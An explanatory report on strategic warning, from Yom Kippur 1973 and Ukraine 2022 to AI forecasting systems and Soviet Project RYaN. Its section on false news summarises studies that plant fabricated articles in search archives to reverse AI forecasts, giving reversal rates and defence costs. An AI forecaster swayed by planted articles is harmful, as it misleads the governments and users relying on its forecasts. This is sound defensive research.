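Leaders have their own reasons not to act on a warning. A former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible consequences, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with many others. Suppose a minister expects to lose 4 points of public standing for calling up the reserves and 10 for being caught unprepared. At a 30% chance of attack, the minister would lose only 3 points on average by doing nothing, although mobilising would save the country 21.

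Analysts lose some of their credibility because people misread the record. If an analyst warns ten times of a 30% chance of attack, nobody acts on the warnings, and no attack comes, there are good grounds for doubt, since accurate warnings would produce that record only about 3% of the time. If the government mobilised each time and cut the risk to 10%, there would be no attack after any of the ten warnings about 35% of the time. To judge whether to trust an analyst, leaders therefore need a record of their own responses as well as of the warnings.

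Even accurate warnings can lose their effect when repeated. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times. Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, secretly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date, and each time the attack did not come. He gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940. According to Grabo, the Dutch did not alert their forces. The Belgians, who had also received repeated warnings, put theirs on general alert.

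### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan, Mossad's spy in Cairo, sent the code word for imminent war, then told the head of Mossad in London that it would begin in mid-May. Long-range aircraft from other Arab states were arriving in Egypt, which met one of the conditions in Israel's "Concept". INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* quotes Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still telling the government on 24 April that the likelihood of an Egyptian attack in May was "very small". Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war anyway under the code name Blue-White. The army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward, and no attack came.

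Historians disagree about why.

| Explanation | Was the warning right? | Did the alert prevent a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred Egypt | Yes | Yes |
| Sadat waited for Syria | Yes | No |
| The Soviet Union made Sadat wait | Yes | No |
| Egypt did not mean to attack then | No | No |

Israel and the West long accepted the first explanation. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) gives the second, that Syria's president, Hafez Assad, asked for a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons and Sadat agreed. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) gives the third, that the Soviets restrained Sadat. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, took credit for getting them to do so, but *We Will be Two Ismails* argues that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October.

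*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) defends the fourth account, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings. It finds that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that the reservists were there for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The minutes are good evidence of what Israelis believed but cannot show what Sadat intended, so the case against a planned May attack rests on the memoirs. None of the four accounts credits the alert with stopping a war.

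Decision-makers in October had none of this information. They saw that Zeira had predicted quiet and it had stayed quiet. Insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool, and Dayan and Elazar became reluctant to challenge him. Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources in September. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, Zeira's head of research, judged the risk of war low and reminded Golda Meir that military intelligence had been right in May. According to Brookings, she shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

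The alert did have one useful result. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but nobody followed the instruction when the time came.

Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, doubts that the intelligence assessments mattered much. He argues that Israel's leaders expected a war in the second half of 1973 and had decided long before not to strike first or mobilise. On the morning of 6 October, Meir ruled out a first strike, which supports his argument, but she also ordered a larger call-up. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed political ban on mobilising, unless the ban applied only until war was certain.

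Kipnis also points to negotiation, a response that the calculation above leaves out. In February 1973 Sadat's envoy, Hafez Ismail, secretly offered Kissinger talks on the principles of a peace agreement, to be ready by September. Meir refused. Sadat was preparing a limited war in case the offer failed, so Israel in effect had a forecast of war if there were no talks. *We Will be Two Ismails* is more sceptical of the offer, noting that Egypt's war minister was coordinating plans in Moscow and Damascus at the time, though those plans fit either account. A list of responses to a warning should still include negotiation, since an alert does nothing about the opponent's reasons for attacking.

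### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat early enough for a government to prepare for it or prevent it. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is about to start or has started. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that definitions vary. Some separate the two by time, with months or years for strategic warning and days or weeks for tactical, and others by the scale of the threat or the rank of the reader. Proctor also quotes John Bird, a former senior US warning officer, who said that notice given too late does not count as warning.

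Grabo argues that evidence often gets less clear as an attack approaches, though many officials assume the opposite and think they can safely wait for tactical warning. An attacker makes the moves that are hardest to hide weeks or months ahead. Once its divisions and supplies are in place, it only has to hold staff conferences, issue ammunition and give the final order. Observers can easily miss these steps, so the last days may even look like a lull.

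By 1 August 1968 the Soviet Union had largely finished deploying its forces around Czechoslovakia, and US analysts judged them ready to invade. Moscow instead reached a political agreement with the Czechoslovak government. US assessments then began to emphasize the danger less, although more Soviet troops were still arriving. The Soviet Union invaded later that month.

Dates are especially unreliable. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned starting date, of which about 51% began on time, 44% were late and 5% were early. Bad weather and administrative problems were the most common reasons for delay. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the enemy has ordered an attack for tomorrow, and tomorrow is quiet. If 44% of ordered attacks start late and the enemy never cancels one, the chance that the attack is still coming is

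0.9 × 0.44 / (0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1) ≈ 80%.

Enemies do cancel attacks, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but one quiet day should not end the alert.

In October 1969 the main US warning report began predicting a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks its editors dropped the prediction, though they still believed it, because readers were tired of hearing about an attack that had not come. The offensive began in mid-February. Two years later the assessments predicted a similar attack but mostly avoided calling it imminent, and it came in December.

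Grabo therefore ranks the questions by how well analysts can answer them. They have a good chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack, less chance of telling when the preparations will be complete, and the least chance of naming the day. If this ranking is right, a government that waits for the last piece of evidence will often never get it, so it does better to decide on a response when the build-up becomes clear.

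Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, wants to drop the terms "strategic" and "tactical" because agencies use them inconsistently. The distinction is still useful as long as a warning states how much time it leaves to respond.

### Whom to tell

A government that believes an attack is likely can keep the warning among its own leaders, share it with allies, confront the opponent or publish it.

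| Audience | Risk to sources | Effect on the opponent | If no attack comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | Lowest | None, unless it notices the preparations | Few people know |
| Allies | Higher with each government told | Stronger if allies promise to respond | Allies may doubt the next warning |
| The opponent | High, since it can look for the leak | Direct, and it can back down quietly | The opponent may deny that it planned anything |
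| The public | High | Removes surprise, but backing down is more visible | Everyone sees a false alarm |

Publishing a conclusion without the evidence helps protect sources, but people then have to take the claim on trust. The opponent may still work out the source if only a few people knew the plan.

In the first example, a government that has mobilised still faces an expected loss of 4 from an attack (0.1 × 40), on top of the 5 it has already spent. Publishing the warning can save at most 4, so the government should keep quiet if publication would expose a spy whose future reports are worth more than that. The case for publishing is stronger if the government cannot protect itself without allies, or if civilians need time to leave.

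A warning to an opponent also needs time to work. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* recounts that on the morning of 6 October 1973 Meir asked the US ambassador to pass on a request to restrain the Arab states, and Kissinger appealed to Sadat and Assad. By then their armies were hours from attacking. With an earlier message, Sadat might have realized in time to call off the attack that he had lost the element of surprise.

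### The disclosures before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The United States and Britain directed warnings at all four audiences in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In November 2021 CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow to tell the Kremlin what Washington had seen. In early December US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Washington accused Russia of preparing to stage an attack on its own proxies as a pretext for war, and Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. On 3 February US officials described a Russian plan to film a fake atrocity with actors and corpses. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade.

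The disclosures were meant to deter Putin by removing surprise or, failing that, to spoil his pretexts, unite the allies and give people time to leave. Officials published their conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. When a reporter asked for proof of the plan for the fake film, the State Department's spokesman offered none. Many Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

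The disclosures did not deter the invasion, which began on 24 February. Such a large attack depended less on surprise than the Egyptian crossing in 1973 had, and Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The forecast came true, which improved the reputation of US intelligence but meant the disclosures had failed in their most important aim.

Their other effects are harder to measure. Russia's claims of Ukrainian aggression persuaded few Western governments, but those governments might have rejected them anyway. The allies imposed heavy sanctions within days, but the invasion itself was a strong reason to do so. The Cipher Brief's contributor notes that the most consequential sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. He calls this gap between correct warnings and weak responses the "Warning Paradox",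 though this report uses the phrase differently.

Some who heard the warnings acted on them. The same contributor led an intelligence team at a large company, which moved employees out of danger before the invasion. Ukraine's government was in a harder position. In January President Zelensky complained that the warnings were spreading panic and hurting the economy, and he did not order a general mobilisation until the day of the invasion. A public warning can therefore cause some of the harm of an alert before a country has gained the benefits of preparing.

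US officials also told allies that the attack might come on 16 February. No attack came that day, and Russian officials mocked the prediction. The invasion began eight days later. Grabo's figures would have led her readers to expect such a delay.

### What to put in a warning

A warning should give the chance of attack with and without the proposed response, and cover a period instead of naming a day. "A 30% chance of attack by the end of March if we do nothing, and 10% if we call up two divisions" lets leaders do the calculation above. This wording also protects the analyst from being accused of predicting an attack that never came.

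The warning should also state the assumptions it depends on. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack soon. Davis explains that they assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and that they seldom examined this assumption or pointed out how much their judgement depended on it. The agency later taught analysts to name such assumptions and to list early signs that a judgement needed revising. A reader who knew of the recovery assumption could have asked whether Iraq's debts might make it more aggressive instead of more cautious.

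Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on warnings. A contributor to The Cipher Brief suggests naming one official to turn warnings into decisions, and rehearsing those decisions before a crisis. An official who has already agreed what to do at a forecast probability of 10% or 30% has less to argue about when the warning arrives.

### Looking for evidence that a warning worked

When nothing happens after a warning, analysts can look for a change in the opponent's behaviour. The Defense Post's contributor suggests recording, for example, whether a hostile group stops communicating after an alert, or whether a suspicious vehicle turns back when security at its target increases. He admits these measures are imprecise.

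In the mobilisation example, two of every nine quiet outcomes are prevented attacks, so before looking at any other evidence the chance that a warning worked is about 22%. Suppose the opponent pulls its troops back within a week of the mobilisation in 60% of prevented attacks, but in only 10% of cases where it never meant to attack. Seeing a prompt withdrawal raises the chance that the warning worked to

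2 × 0.6 / (2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.1) ≈ 63%.

The evidence is stronger if the withdrawal began only after the opponent learned of the mobilisation and if, like the best signs of attack, it was hard to fake. An announcement alone is easy to fake. On 15 February 2022 Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base, and nine days later it invaded.

Analysts should also check whether the opponent abandoned its plan or only postponed it. The artillery and bridging equipment that Egypt left near the Suez Canal in May 1973 were much more consistent with postponement. Captured documents, defectors and memoirs may later settle the question, but historians still disagree about Egypt's intentions that May more than fifty years later.

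Davis notes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a record of successful warnings, so most of the lessons come from failures. He reports a 1996 proposal to judge warnings by whether the country was at the right level of readiness, instead of whether it was surprised. By that test Israel did well in May 1973 and badly in October, whether or not Sadat meant to attack in the spring. The test has to include the cost of readiness, or a government could pass it by keeping its army on permanent alert.

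## Using AI systems to forecast contested events

A government deciding whether to mobilise needs to estimate the probability of an attack. It could ask a team of superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that this would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI systems are now much faster and about as accurate on ordinary questions. Their accuracy on contested events is harder to judge, because the people involved can react to a forecast or plant false evidence for the system to find.

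### From question to probability

Most AI forecasting systems consist of a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that guides it through the research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls this program a scaffold. When asked whether one country will attack another by 31 March, a typical system works as follows.

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether the attacker has called up reserves and whether talks are continuing, and writes search queries for each.
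2. It searches recent news, and may also look up market prices or the web page that will settle the question.
3. A model rates each result for relevance and recency, discards the weak ones and may summarise the rest.
4. Several models, or several runs of one model, each write out their reasoning and give a probability.
5. The system combines these probabilities. It may take the average or the median, or pass all the reasoning to another model that produces the final figure.

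Designs differ mainly in the last two steps. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes two leading systems. In the AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, ten copies of a model each search up to six times and give a forecast. A supervising model then searches again where the ten disagree, and replaces their average with its own forecast only if it rates its confidence as high. On yes-or-no questions, a last step moves the result away from 50%, because averages of many forecasts tend to be too close to it. The Grok system, from Elon Musk's xAI, averages eight separate forecasts and has no supervisor.

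Combining forecasts matters because the same system can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and Stadie ran a set of stock-market questions twice. A system that made one forecast per question changed its call (up, down or neither) between runs on 18% of them, while a system that took the median of eight forecasts changed its call on 9%.

### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main public test, ForecastBench, which sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

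In October 2025 superforecasters still led the best AI model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The paper projected a tie for November 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's was the closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

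Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports October scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. On this scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. A forecaster would score 68.9 by assigning a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have settled. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering forecasts,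 and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objects to the age of the data. It also points out that the 2024 group worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's teams discuss and revise theirs. It argues that many of the questions resemble quiz items. Even the market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical risks on which there is little data.

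The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions at the same time, with the professionals' forecasts hidden. In spring 2026 the ten best systems, combined into one team, scored −1.25 against ten professionals on 99 shared questions, where 0 would mean a tie. A similar team had scored about −20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score as −0.26, a difference that chance could easily produce. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals were winning "by a large margin" was therefore already out of date. People still took the top four places when everyone competed individually. Adding weaker systems made the AI team much worse, with a team of all 274 scoring −12.08.

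The live tournaments confirm that the best systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months.

### Adding to the market price or copying it

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and some models mostly repeat it. GPT-4.5 was the best model in October 2025, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, with 26 of 122 matching the price exactly. A forecaster can therefore score well by copying the market price, which doesn't help a user who already knows it.

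Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. By August 2026, 442 had done demonstrably worse than the price. None had done demonstrably better, after allowing for the lucky results expected from 527 tests. Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. Dominus estimates that an entrant who copied the price from the prompt would score 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

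The due-date price is hard to beat because it reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. But three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint from a little-known research group, reports a similar result for the models, though it finds that superforecasters did add information.

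According to Good Judgment's summary of a Financial Times comparison, an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as well as the market did, but no better. In explaining its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on US interest-rate decisions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, for example, traders bet that the central bank would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

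These comparisons matter most for wars and other events that have no market. ForecastBench also tests its own simple models, which have no search tools, with and without the market price. Their median score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Systems that search the news should do better than 51.5, but users can't tell how much better from a score obtained with the price.

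### Which of the questions have reacting targets

The benchmark's two types of question don't separate targets that react from targets that don't. The table sorts six of its questions, slightly shortened.

| Question | Type | Who could change the outcome after seeing a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record? | Market | Nobody in time |
| Will the swimmer Summer McIntosh still hold a world record in a month? | Dataset | Her rivals, who are already trying |
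| Will US authorities report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by January? | Market | Health agencies and farmers |
| Will a measure of expected inflation be higher in a year? | Dataset | Traders and the central bank |
| Will the Philippines have more riots than usual over 30 days? | Dataset | Police and organisers |
| Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 military casualties by 30 September? | Market | Both governments |

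Only the outcome in the first row is as unaffected by forecasts as a storm's track. But a benchmark entry reaches almost nobody who could change any of these outcomes. Generals in Delhi and Islamabad are unlikely to read it, so the score measures how well a system predicts fighting when its forecast has no influence on the fighting. A government that acts on the same forecast can change the outcome, so the system's good record no longer guarantees that the forecast will hold.

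Popular AI systems have influence even if nobody publishes their forecasts. If thousands of depositors each ask the same system whether their bank will fail, and all get the same answer, the effect is close to that of a newspaper headline. Banks and regulators would also have trouble seeing the answer, because it appears only in private conversations. Similar AI models cause a related problem in trading, where they can make signals lose their value faster.

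The market price, by contrast, is public, and people may react to it before the event. Suppose a price of 80% for an attack leads the defender to mobilise and the attacker to give up. The market then has a large error. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own error, so it would classify this question as hard and not penalise entrants who had copied the price. The adjustment is fair to the entrants, but readers of the leaderboard cannot see the reaction.

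Average scores also give little weight to uncertain events. For about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders are already nearly sure of the outcome. A system could do well on those questions and poorly on the wars and crises a government would ask about.

A decision-maker facing a reacting target needs conditional forecasts, one for each possible response. Alexander reports that about a year before his November article, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can forecast the effect of an action. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many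 times, so they can observe the results of choices that nobody makes in real life. Players in a game may react more simply than governments do, so good results would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Experiments with false news

Egypt had to move an army to mislead Israel in 1973. Against a system that searches the news, a false article may be enough.

Fake announcements have fooled people and trading programs. In 2021 a false press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin raised Litecoin's price by about 30% before Walmart denied it. Two studies in 2026 measured how fake articles affect AI forecasts. Both used private archives of past news and published nothing false on the web.

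Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three forecasting systems and tested them on 500 ForecastBench questions that had already settled. The systems searched an archive of 17.4 million articles and could find only those available before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang then added false articles that supported one answer, which was "yes" in the main test. One false article pushed 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% above that level, and ten pushed 89% above it.

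Some of these forecasts would have crossed 50% without the false articles. Running the same system again moved 12% of forecasts across 50%, and five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30% of eligible forecasts upwards across it. Five false articles moved 74%, so the false content accounted for about 44 percentage points. One system gave a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. Five false articles raised this to 95%, but Tether stayed solvent.

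These were weak forecasters built on small open models. Before anyone interfered, the best had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by assigning every question a 15% probability, the rate at which such events happened. The study therefore shows that the vulnerability exists, but not how serious it is in the leading systems.

In November 2026, Zhang and Stadie tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, on 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, using one false article per question. They first placed the article directly in the material the model would use. It reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. A genuine new article in the same place changed only about a third as many decisions, so the models were not just responding to fresh news.

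Next they left the article in the archive for each system to find. They rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system from published descriptions and compared them with a simple system that searched once. On stock questions, the two rebuilt systems found the article in about 90% of runs and the simple one in 17%. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

| Subject | Simple system | AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | Grok system (rebuilt) |
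|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| Stocks | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |

About 20% of the simple system's stock forecasts and 5% of its prediction-market forecasts reversed even when it had not found the article, so the smaller figures are partly noise. The politics row is the most worrying for anyone who forecasts contested events. A thorough search normally improves a forecast, but it also makes the system more likely to find the false article.

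The rebuilt systems searched archives of at most about 4,500 short passages. On the open web, a false article competes with far more text, so the 90% figure is probably too high for a real search. Neither study gave superforecasters the same articles, so the studies don't show whether people would have resisted the false ones better.

The false article had little effect on average accuracy. On the stock questions, the simple systems predicted the right direction 48% of the time without it and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article happened to point the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. The two effects cancelled out because whoever planted the article was guessing. Someone who knows the truth, such as a government planning an attack, would always point the article the wrong way.

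### What the defences cost

Forecasting systems usually filter their search results for relevance, which can increase the share of false articles they use. Lu and Zhang's stricter system kept at most five articles instead of ten and required higher relevance. False articles written to answer a question are highly relevant to it, so the stricter filter mostly removed real ones. About 74% of the articles it kept were false, compared with 41% for the looser filter. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, the false ones moved its forecasts by 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the looser system. The stricter system was more accurate when nobody interfered, so a developer who tested only on honest news would have preferred it. It also had different instructions, which stressed how often such events usually happen, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

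A second kind of filter uses a model to judge whether each passage is false. In Zhang and Stadie's test, the models flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the genuine ones, since a model can't verify an event that happened after its training. If one passage in 100 is false, such a filter would flag about 46 of every 100, and only one of those would be false. The discarded genuine news may include the first report of a real attack.

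Another defence is to make separate forecasts from separate parts of the evidence and take the median. Suppose seven forecasts, each from a different article, are 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 95%. The last comes from a false article, but the median is still 15%. If four of the seven articles are false and each leads to a forecast of about 95%, the median is about 95%. The method works only while false articles are a minority.

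Zhang and Stadie combined the two defences, splitting the archive into eight parts and filtering each one. With four false articles, reversals fell to the level expected by chance, about 9%. With sixteen articles of a kind that the filter often missed, 18% of opposing forecasts reversed, though that estimate rests on 42 questions. The protection had a price even when there was no attack:

- It changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% when the researchers simply ran the undefended system again.
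- It discarded 39% of the genuine passages.
- It left the system without a clear call on 76% of questions, up from 62%.
- Each forecast took 48 model calls, where the simplest system makes one.

Splitting the evidence in this way also requires control of the archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have. A list of approved publishers is simpler. In Lu and Zhang's test, it stopped articles from unknown sites without making ordinary forecasts less accurate, but it failed when false articles carried an approved publisher's name. The systems themselves gave no protection, since articles moved the forecasts equally whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site. For the list to be useful, the system therefore has to verify where each article came from.

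### Checks before relying on a forecast

Users can test a particular forecast even though they can't fix the system that produced it. The first four checks apply to any question, and the rest matter most when someone would gain from a wrong answer.

1. Decide whether the target could react to what you will do with the forecast. If it could, ask for a probability for each action open to you, including doing nothing.
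2. Look up the market price, if there is one, and ask the system for a forecast without using it. If the two agree, you have some independent support. If the system used the price, you have only the market's opinion.
3. Ask for the system's record on live questions of the same kind, compared with the market price or with how often such events usually happen. An average that includes sports and share prices says little about wars.
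4. Run the question several times. If the forecasts fall on both sides of the level at which you would act, the system can't settle the decision.
5. Read the explanation as well as the number. In 29% of the AIA Forecaster's runs with a false article in its material, the supervising model's explanation mentioned that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The final forecast seldom reflected that doubt.
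6. Find the article that matters most, remove it and run the question again. Suppose the chance of attack is 40% with the article and 10% without it. In the earlier mobilisation example, calling up the army was worthwhile above about 6%, so the government should act in either case. If the forecast falls to 2%, everything depends on whether the article is true.
7. Confirm the event in that article through someone you contact yourself, and look for signs beyond the headlines, such as workplaces emptied by a call-up of reserves.
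8. Be more careful when the deadline is close. On ForecastBench stock questions, a false article reversed 72% of the simple systems' opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30.
9. Save the forecast, the date and the articles behind it. Without them nobody can later distinguish a bad forecast from one that false news had shifted.

When there is no time for the seventh check, the user should take only minor precautions, such as dispersing aircraft, and keep looking for confirmation.

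## Using AI in strategic warning

A forecasting system answers users' questions, but a warning system has to watch many possible attackers at once and raise an alarm before anyone asks. The Soviet Union tried to build a warning system in the 1980s, using a computer model and long lists of signs for its spies to look for.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, launched Project RYaN in May 1981. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might destroy them in a surprise nuclear strike. RYaN comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

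The KGB developed the computer model in the 1970s. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted data items into one figure for Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts who ran the model thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

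The model measured strength, and its designers assumed that a much stronger America might attack. A stagnating Soviet economy could therefore push the figure towards 40 without any change in American plans. The Politburo, the ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly. PFIAB suspected that a single number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. But PFIAB could not tell how much the model influenced them, and found no evidence that they had based any plans on it.

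The system also relied on reports from KGB officers abroad. In February 1983 headquarters sent its London office 20 tasks, such as finding out how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, shows from East German files that the list later grew to 292 signs, some involving the White House car park. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them. Neither service seems to have ranked the signs or decided how many would amount to a warning.

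### How asking for signs produces them

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called the result a "vicious circle". Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more.

Suppose each of the 292 signs appears in 5% of ordinary months for innocent reasons. Headquarters will hear of about 15 signs a month. If it becomes alarmed and tells its officers to look harder, and they report each sign twice as often, it will hear of about 29. The danger will seem to have doubled although nothing in the West has changed. Analysts can allow for this by recording how hard officers searched as well as what they found.

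Many signs were also ambiguous. The KGB and the East Germans had good sources inside NATO and knew in detail how the alliance planned to manage a crisis. The plans were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack, but both services decided that NATO could equally use them to launch an attack of its own.

It is unclear how much of the reporting was inflated. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, remembered RYaN as "window dressing", a stream of regular reports that no country meant to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Some offices may have exaggerated while others just filed routine reports.

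Historians also dispute how close RYaN came to causing a war. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gordievsky said that Moscow sent urgent telegrams suggesting that the countdown to a real strike might have begun. PFIAB thought the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles argues that the story rests mostly on Gordievsky's memory, and that historians who have worked in East European archives find much less alarm. He describes RYaN in 1983 as a "fledgling" project. East German files support this description, since the KGB created its special RYaN division only in July 1984.

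The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published Soviet documents showing that in 1983 senior officials feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. But fearing an attack is different from expecting one soon, and Miles finds no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected one during the exercise.

### What AI does in warning now

Modern systems do four main jobs: tracking indicators, estimating the risk of conflict, generating scenarios after a shock, and playing the adversary.

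Systems that track indicators scan news, social media and satellite images for changes such as troop movements. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, runs a short-term warning system of this kind called the Conflict Alert System.

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a conflict-risk model run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. It projected about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (2024) describes another model, which uses newspaper text to estimate the risk of violence in more than 170 countries, with a focus on sudden outbreaks in peaceful ones.

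The hard test for a conflict model is predicting which peaceful countries will see fighting. ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025) argues that long-range models have never predicted anything surprising about real conflicts. That may be too sweeping, but a government learns nothing new from a forecast of more fighting in Ukraine and none in Denmark.

Some newer systems answer specific questions. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that in May the magazine asked the research organisation RAND to try its new system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, on Iran. Without using classified intelligence, the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or give way to another by the end of the year, which was higher than many experts would have said. Some readers of the forecast could affect the result. Iran's rulers, for example, might tighten their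 control, and their opponents might be encouraged. Separate forecasts conditional on renewed war and on a lasting truce would be more useful.

### The SCSP and Alan Turing Institute study

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examines what intelligence agencies can expect from AI. The study, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on three years of literature and on interviews with officials, academics and companies. The researchers concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They saw most promise in tracking risk indicators and working out what might follow a shock, especially in countries that analysts seldom watch. They compared this to mapping dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike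 the match.

Researchers found two main obstacles to using AI in strategic warning. Data are scarce because wars and coups are rare and nobody has recorded their causes consistently. Most datasets hold a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but the researchers would like tens of thousands. Individual decisions are also hard to model. A leader may act on impulse or hide a plan, and no system would have been tracking the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

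Their proposal has three phases:

- Agencies agree on common standards and fill the gaps in their data, including data on how leaders think.
- They build many separate models, some on public data and some on secret data, and analysts compare the results.
- They combine what they have learned in one simulation and run it thousands of times to see how conflicts might start.

Based on a rough comparison with the cost of new government bodies, the first phase might cost $10–60 million a year and the second $240–460 million. The third depends on finding a "standard model of conflict", a tested theory comparable to those in physics. That is a lot to hope for, because governments that learn of such a theory can change what they do.

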